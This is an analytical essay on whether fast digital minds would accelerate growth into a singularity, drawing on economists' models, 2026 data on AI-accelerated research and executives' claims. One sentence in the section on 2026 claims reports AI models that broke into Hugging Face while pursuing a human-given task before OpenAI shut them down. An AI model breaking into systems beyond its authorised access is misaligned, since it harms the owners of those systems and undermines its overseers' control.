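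Hanson thought that billions of digital minds could live and work in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to shed all of that as heat. This estimate assumes computers with mechanical parts the size of molecules, which nobody has built. On such computers, each mind would use less than a three-hundredth of the energy a biological brain uses per hour of subjective time.

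Tiny workers could speed up some physical processes. If heat has to travel through a piece of metal to escape, the cooling time is proportional to the square of the thickness, so a part 260 times thinner would cool more than 60,000 times faster. A miniature factory could therefore make miniature parts very quickly. But a dam would still have to be large enough to hold back a river, and its concrete would still take weeks to reach full strength.

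Uploads would also need more computer chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Shulman argues that chip companies now expand cautiously because a fall in demand would lose them a great deal of money and because they can't find enough skilled staff. Even so, some makers of complicated products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years. Digital minds could supply as many expert engineers as the work required. At first they would direct human workers to do the physical work, and robots would gradually take over. This makes much faster construction plausible, but it doesn't show that a factory could be built in a day.

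A long construction time doesn't necessarily mean slow growth, though. It limits growth most when few things can be built at once. Shulman notes that human populations can't grow by much more than about 4% a year, whereas an animal that lays hundreds of eggs can multiply much faster. Similarly, if a factory took a year to build, but every finished factory could build ten more at once, the number of factories would grow 11-fold each year.

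Waste heat would probably be the hardest physical limit to avoid on Earth. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Shulman estimates that Earth could sustain about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 digital minds for each person if their computers were as energy-efficient as brains. On his figures, that is roughly a thousand times humanity's current energy use, which allows for ten doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach the limit in about 26 years, and Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, would reach it in ten months.

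Growth could continue in space. Shulman puts the energy available in the solar system at about two billion times Earth's limit, which is enough for only 31 more doublings.

Distance would become a problem too. Hanson noted that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads. A message through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, so the sender waits a fifth of a second for a reply. With a million-fold speed-up, that wait would feel like more than two days. Two such uploads would have to be within about 100 metres of each other to talk without pauses longer than a subjective second. New ideas might therefore seem to take days to reach another continent, even if they spread through one building almost instantly.

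### Weak links in production

The economist Charles Jones and several co-authors compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A phone company with unlimited free software would still need screens, batteries and delivery vans. As software became cheaper, the company would spend a growing share of its money on everything else.

Economists see the same pattern in whole countries and call it the *Baumol effect*. Most of the economy used to be farming, but farmers became so productive that food is now a small part of it. Health care and education, where productivity has grown slowly, have taken a larger share. If digital minds made some things very cheap, the things they could not improve might make up most of the economy.

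The effect on total output depends on how easily people can replace one good with another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose the price of one good doubles relative to another. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 30% less of it relative to the other good. If it is 1, they buy half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes if digital minds produce 1,000 times as much of some goods and no more of the rest.

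| Share of spending that starts on the plentiful goods | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |
| 99% | 91 | 933 | 981 |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives the same results as the bottleneck formula, with p as the share of spending. If people could replace the scarce goods more easily, the gains would be much larger.

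According to Shulman, most economists consider very fast growth extremely unlikely, but many of them reject, without noticing, the premise that digital minds could do everything a person can. They say that somebody would still have to manage companies, market products or start new businesses. People do all those jobs, so such digital minds could do them too. This reply is especially strong for uploads, because an upload that couldn't manage a company as well as the original manager would be a failed copy.

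Shulman also doubts that a small weak link could prevent large gains. If services that only biological humans can provide started at 1% of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else were 0.5, their share would reach 99% only after everything else had become about 10,000 times more plentiful. Total output would by then have risen 99-fold. Growth would stay low only if people had very unusual tastes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives the example of a society that cares only about time with the original *Mona Lisa*, whose members would not give up an hour with the painting for a palace the size of a planet.

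This works well for things people buy for their own enjoyment, but less well for things needed to make something else. Someone can live comfortably without seeing the *Mona Lisa*. But if every computer chip needed a crystal that took a year to grow, having a thousand times as much of everything else would not produce any more chips that year. Chip makers could grow more crystals at once, which would solve the problem after a year, or look for another material, which might require a long series of experiments.

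### Law and consent

Even short legal delays could greatly reduce the speed-up from digital minds. A company of uploads running 100 times faster than humans could do a year's work in 3.65 days. If the law required ten human approvals during the project, and work stopped for a day each time, the project would take 13.65 days and the speed-up would fall from 100 to 27. Shulman expects that people would often just sign what their digital advisers gave them, as executives and politicians already do with their staff's work. That would remove most of the delay, but it would also defeat the purpose of having a person decide.

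Building rules could be a larger obstacle. Shulman accepts that places such as New York and San Francisco restrict construction so tightly that homes can sell for several times what they cost to build. But he points out that cities have gone up quickly in China and Dubai. He thinks a country would probably allow robot factories if they could make it a hundred times richer, and that others would then feel pressure to follow.

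Something similar happened inside OpenAI in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers only some projects or countries may therefore change where people do the work more than how much they do.

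Governments could still slow the whole process if enough of them acted together. Shulman suggests they might want to track where advanced chips are so that they could regulate them later if necessary, but says they would have to set up the tracking years in advance.

The uploads would also depend on the consent of their neighbours. However fast they thought, they would run on computers in buildings that needed land, power and cooling. Benford expected people who had gone ahead to need protection from those they had left behind. Uploads could guard their buildings with robots, but having to defend themselves from most of humanity would give them a further reason to move slowly and negotiate.

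### AI research as a measured case

Nobody can test these limits on uploads, but AI companies already use large numbers of fast digital workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents have affected its own research. According to the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

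Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day, but running time is a poor measure of the quality of their work, and researchers still complained about the agents' judgement.

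OpenAI had explained in September why progress would not keep pace with these numbers. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which become the bottleneck. Computing power for experiments is another limit. Agents also needed people to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

There is also some evidence about the overall effect from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)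 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) says Anthropic's staff had informally reported that AI made researchers 12 times as productive. O'Shei argues that faster researchers still have to wait for computers, electricity and clean data before they can find out whether an idea works.

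A simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt helps to compare the two numbers. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, progress in this model is proportional to:

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

If labour became 12 times as productive and computing power stayed the same, progress would be 3.9 times as fast. The bottleneck formula assumes that labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other. With p at 55%, it gives a speed-up of only 2.0, which is closer to METR's estimate. This is weak evidence for a bottleneck, because the staff may have exaggerated and Anthropic's computing power was also growing. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in computing for experiments.

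The difference between the two formulas would matter far more for uploads. If labour became 1,000 times as productive, progress would be 45 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula but only 2.2 times as fast under the bottleneck formula. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, so AI research has probably not reached its limit yet.

Digital researchers can work quickly in fields that don't need a laboratory, such as mathematics. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, whereas a mistake in a drug trial could take years to find.

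### People who stay biological

In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg asked what would happen if technology accumulated faster than knowledge of it spread. People with the best tools could use them to get the next ones sooner, and the gap between them and everyone else would grow exponentially.

Sandberg also described forces that would narrow the gap. Scientists publish their results, and latecomers can skip the expensive early stages. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because few people besides the rich had one. By 1998, a large part of the population did. An advanced group can also gain by trading with a less advanced one. A small group would struggle to get far ahead in every field because it would lack the necessary specialists.

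Uploads would weaken some of these forces. A few hundred well-chosen people, copied many times, might cover most specialisms. Trade could continue, but in economic theory both sides can gain from trade even if the slower side earns too little to live on. If a digital worker cost a few cents an hour, a biological person doing the same job might earn no more than that.

In the Nelson-Phelps model, biological people would eventually stop falling further behind. If they closed 5% of the gap each year while digital minds pushed the frontier forward at 30% a year, they would settle at about 14% of the frontier level of technology, or a little over seven years behind it. Under the logistic pattern, in which a large gap makes catching up harder, they would fall further behind every year. Sandberg's question is therefore partly whether people could skip intermediate steps.

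Whether technology in use kept up with the frontier would depend on whose use was counted. If most minds were uploads, the average level of technology in use across all minds could be close to the frontier even if no biological person had adopted anything new for ten years.

Biological people could benefit from many inventions without understanding them, just as they can take a pill without knowing any chemistry. Shulman's example is a robot nanny that would be available day and night and adapt to the child, so the family would have little to learn. People could also become richer without adopting anything. Some governments already spend about half of national income, and if output grew a hundredfold, the same share could pay everyone a very large income. Shulman adds that this depends on people keeping some political influence, or on those in charge being willing to share.

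Other benefits would take longer to reach biological people. Uploads might design a thousand promising drugs in a week, but doctors would still have to test them on biological volunteers. If a disease took ten years to develop, a trial of a drug to prevent it might take ten years as well.

People who lived so much more slowly could also struggle to keep political influence. With a 100-fold speed-up, uploads would live through 400 subjective years between elections held four years apart. If a human parliament spent a year debating whether to allow a new technology, the uploads would either wait a subjective century for the decision or use the technology without permission.

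## Whether the result would be a singularity

The last premise of the argument is that progress would accelerate into a singularity if slow human adoption no longer held it back. Writers define the word so differently that a society of uploads could be a singularity under one definition but not another. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, some of which conflict. For example, some writers mean a period of accelerating change, while others mean the moment when change stops accelerating and begins to slow down.

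In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people often make together: that technology will at some point develop extremely fast (*verticality*), that someone will create minds far better than human ones (*superintelligence*), and that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards (*unpredictability*). He asked whether very fast change and superintelligent minds would amount to a singularity if people had predicted the outcome fairly well. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling to avoid misunderstanding. Vinge replied that he saw verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

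The table tests a society of uploads who run faster than humans but are no cleverer.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What has to happen | Would fast copies of ordinary people be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite growth | Some quantity becomes infinite by a fixed date | Only in a model |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Minds design better minds, which design better ones still | No, though they might start one |
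| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | Humans can no longer understand or predict events | Partly, because events would be hard to follow |
| New growth mode (Hanson) | The economy begins to double many times faster | Yes, if bottlenecks allow it |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | The growth rate itself keeps rising | Yes, if uploads do most ordinary work as well as research |

### Growth that becomes infinite

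*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the strictest definition of a singularity, an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. An upload economy could meet this definition only in a model, because in reality something the model leaves out would intervene first. Sandberg compares growth equations that reach infinity with theories of gravity, which also produce infinities but work well elsewhere. On this view, such an equation may be a useful warning that some big change will come before the date at which it reaches infinity.

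Whether progress meets the strict definition also depends on what people choose to measure. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. But each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gained 40 points a year, its rating would rise steadily, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent would grow by about 26% a year.

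Hutter shows that the choice of scale can even create an infinity. Suppose a program's skill is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect play. Rating it by 1/(1 − skill) instead turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. As the program approaches perfect play, its rating goes to infinity, although its games barely change.

### Faster minds and better minds

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still.

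Fast copies of ordinary people would not meet Good's definition, because each copy would be only as clever as the person it came from. Vinge agreed in 1998 that such uploads would not become much greater "within themselves", though they would still look superhuman in a way to outsiders.

The line between speed and intelligence is not sharp. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, which suggests that speed and intelligence differ. But many programs give better answers when they have more time to compute, and people often make better decisions when they have longer to think. If a human had an hour to answer a question and an upload had a subjective month, the upload would probably answer it better. The benefit of extra time must have some limit, because more thought cannot supply facts that nobody has collected.

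A large society of uploads might also be more intelligent than any of its members, as an ant colony seems to be more intelligent than an ant. Hutter allows for this but sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more people take part. Copies of the same engineer would be especially bad at catching one another's mistakes.

Uploads could still start an intelligence explosion by improving themselves. Hutter expects virtual minds to be easy to copy and modify, so uploads could try thousands of small changes on copies of themselves and keep the changes that helped. They would then differ from ordinary human minds run at high speed, and the explosion would depend on how many helpful changes they could find.

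### Understanding events and following them

Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded". He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a simple, smooth description fails. He told the other participants in 1998 that he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

Vinge compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can. He added that groups of people already understand and run systems too complicated for any one of them. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he thought the milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than in the past, was more secure.

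The objections to the claim that the result would be unpredictable are stronger for uploads than for artificial minds. Bostrom argued that people could predict a lot about a world run by superintelligent minds if they knew what those minds valued. Uploads would begin with the values of particular people whom friends and employers already knew. An upload of an ambitious lawyer would presumably still want to win cases. Hanson could write a book about the wages, friendships and working habits of uploads because he assumed they would remain human in these ways. Although nobody could test his conclusions, economists could check his reasoning.

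Outsiders would find it much harder to keep up with events. If uploads ran 1,000 times faster than humans, they would live through almost three years in each calendar day. Hutter suggests that outsiders could record what happened and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind as they watched. Watching one calendar day of a single upload's life at normal speed would take 1,000 days, so a historian might understand every event of that day, but too late for it to matter.

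Hutter thinks that outsiders would eventually lose even this kind of understanding. A digital society would have good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Outsiders might be able to measure how much heat the computers gave off without knowing what the uploads were doing.

### Faster growth and steady acceleration

Uploads best fit Hanson's meaning of "singularity". He uses the word for a jump to a much higher rate of growth, whether or not anyone becomes more intelligent, so the beginnings of farming and industry were singularities too.

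Still, to match even the smallest jump in Hanson's history, the world economy would have to start doubling 60 times as fast as it does now. At the 30% a year growth that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, it would double less than six times as fast, so an upload economy could grow explosively and still fall well short of Hanson's pattern.

A singularity in Kurzweil's sense requires the growth rate to keep rising. Sandberg describes a model in which knowledge grows in proportion to both existing knowledge and computing power. Kurzweil assumes that computing power grows exponentially, in which case the growth rate of knowledge does too. If that rate began at 2% a year and doubled every decade, it would reach 32% after 40 years, but it would never become infinite.

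Sandberg asks why knowledge in this model does not also speed up the growth of computing power. If it did, the equation would reach infinity by a fixed date. Kurzweil had considered faster patterns of growth and tentatively rejected them, partly because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

### How a singularity would look from inside

Hanson forecast that an upload economy would double every month. If the uploads ran 1,000 times faster than humans, each doubling would take about 83 subjective years, so they would see their economy grow by less than 1% per subjective year. That is slower than growth seems to people today, when the world economy doubles in about 15 years. A human outside the upload economy would see its output grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

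How fast the economy would seem to grow depends on how fast the uploads run. If it doubled every month, uploads running at 180 times human speed would experience each doubling as taking 15 years, the same as today. Slower uploads would feel that the economy was growing faster than it does now.

A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates the same point about infinite growth. As Ord explains, the model starts from computers whose speed doubles every two years because researchers keep improving them. Suppose the researchers then become programs that run on those computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The times for all the doublings add up to four years, after which the computers would be infinitely fast. To the researchers, however, every doubling still takes two years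 of work. They experience ordinary exponential progress that never ends, and never reach the singularity that outsiders expect after four years.

In reality the wait for each new generation of chips could not shrink to nothing, so the computers would never become infinitely fast.

Hutter calls the participants in such a process *insiders* and the biological people who watch it *outsiders*. He distinguishes a *speed explosion*, in which computing power grows very rapidly, from an *intelligence explosion*, in which minds become far more intelligent than humans. What insiders and outsiders experience depends on how the extra computing power is used.

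| Use of the extra computing power | What insiders would notice | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the uploads and their whole virtual world | Nothing, except that the outside world had slowed down | A society too fast to follow |
| Speeding up only the uploads | More time to think, but long waits for new information | Faster decisions based on the same facts |
| Adding more uploads at the same speed | A larger society with more inventions | More inventions each year |

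If the whole virtual world speeds up together, no clock inside it could show the insiders the change. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not feel like an explosion to anyone taking part. The outsiders could not witness unlimited growth in intelligence either, because they would lose the ability to recognise it. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

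Outsiders would certainly notice the computers if their number kept growing. Hutter expects that people would then compete with the digital society for resources and lose. A society that used a fixed amount of matter more and more efficiently would disturb outsiders much less.

### What this means for the claim about adaptation

The argument for uploading rests on the premise that the pace of human adaptation limits progress. Running everybody faster would remove that limit only in calendar time, because people would still need as much subjective time to adapt.

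Suppose a digital society, including its laboratories and factories, runs 1,000 times faster than ours. In each subjective year, inventors advance the technological frontier by 2% and users close 5% of the gap between the technology they use and that frontier. In the Nelson-Phelps model, technology in use settles at 71% of the frontier and about 17 subjective years behind it, as it would in a human society with the same rates. To outsiders, that lag would be about six days.

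The outsiders would be much worse off by comparison. If they closed 5% of the gap every calendar year, they would settle at about 0.25% of the frontier. Under the logistic pattern, they would keep falling further behind.

The outcome is different if the uploads speed up but their laboratories do not. A week-long materials test would last 19 subjective years. The uploads would have plenty of time to learn about each invention before the next one arrived, so their own slowness would no longer limit progress. They would probably feel that technology had almost stopped. Progress might still be faster by the calendar than it is now, because they would plan each experiment more carefully, but it could hardly seem too fast for them to keep up with.

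Copying digital minds reduces both the subjective time and the calendar time a society must spend learning in order to adapt, whereas running them faster reduces only the calendar time.

People who uploaded to keep up with a singularity would therefore no longer see one, if they could keep up at all. Vinge agreed in 1998 that someone who became more than human would reasonably think of it as a horizon, which moves back as a traveller approaches. He kept the word "singularity" because the change might be so great that the traveller would not remain the same person, much as an embryo does not simply become an improved embryo. That reason applies less to uploads who remain ordinary people.

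A brain-computer interface would leave its user an outsider for longer. Hutter argues that a biological brain has limited capacity even with a direct link to a computer. If the machine part kept growing, as in Kurzweil's version of merging, the person would gradually become an insider.

### Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had already started. They were talking about artificial intelligence, not uploads, and they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

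In January, Elon Musk said on the Moonshots podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He was more cautious at the end of the month, when he reacted on X to a social network for AI agents by writing, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). In July he wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity".

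Musk's comparison describes a point of no return rather than a period of very fast change. In physics, an astronaut can cross the event horizon of a large enough black hole without feeling anything unusual. Hutter suggested in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable, but he thought it philosophically difficult to say whether people had passed that point, because it depends partly on how free they are to change course. No measurement made in 2026 could easily prove Musk wrong. His more testable forecasts have done badly. Electrek (2026) notes that he predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

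Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," on the Relentless podcast on 25 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, traces his meaning to "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 blog post in which Altman expected a gradual transformation, with people soon treating each new ability of AI as routine. This view is closest to Kurzweil's steady acceleration, although Kurzweil also expected an unmistakable break around 2045, when humans and computers would merge.

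Altman's version is also hard to test, because almost any new ability could count as evidence that the singularity had arrived. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject his claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to complete a task humans had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

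Other leaders chose their words more carefully. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the progress towards it is still to come. Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closest to Good's meaning, but he was making a forecast. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published in May, he put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In a post the next month, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he wrote that AI systems might soon be able to design and build more capable successors on their own. He also included a short story about a good singularity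 in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (2026).

Good's definition is the clearest test of where things stood in 2026. AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produced better AI, but Axios reported in August that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. An intelligence explosion might have been starting, but it still depended on people. Axios added that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

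### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that rapid improvement in computers would accelerate growth only if computers could easily replace other inputs, such as human labour. If they could, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital, which includes machines and software. He looked for such signs in economic statistics, and most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income had risen, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

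About nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity, which suggests that AI had not yet changed the result of the productivity test. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could still begin in a few laboratories before it visibly affected national statistics. Nordhaus's tests would also give little warning if computers suddenly became able to replace workers in nearly every job.

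Affordable uploads would change the result of these tests, because with suitable robots they could do nearly all human work. Capital's share of income would then rise towards about 95%, with the rest going to land and natural resources, and by Nordhaus's reasoning growth should accelerate. Statisticians would see the acceleration within a few years, which would be several thousand subjective years for uploads running 1,000 times faster than human brains.
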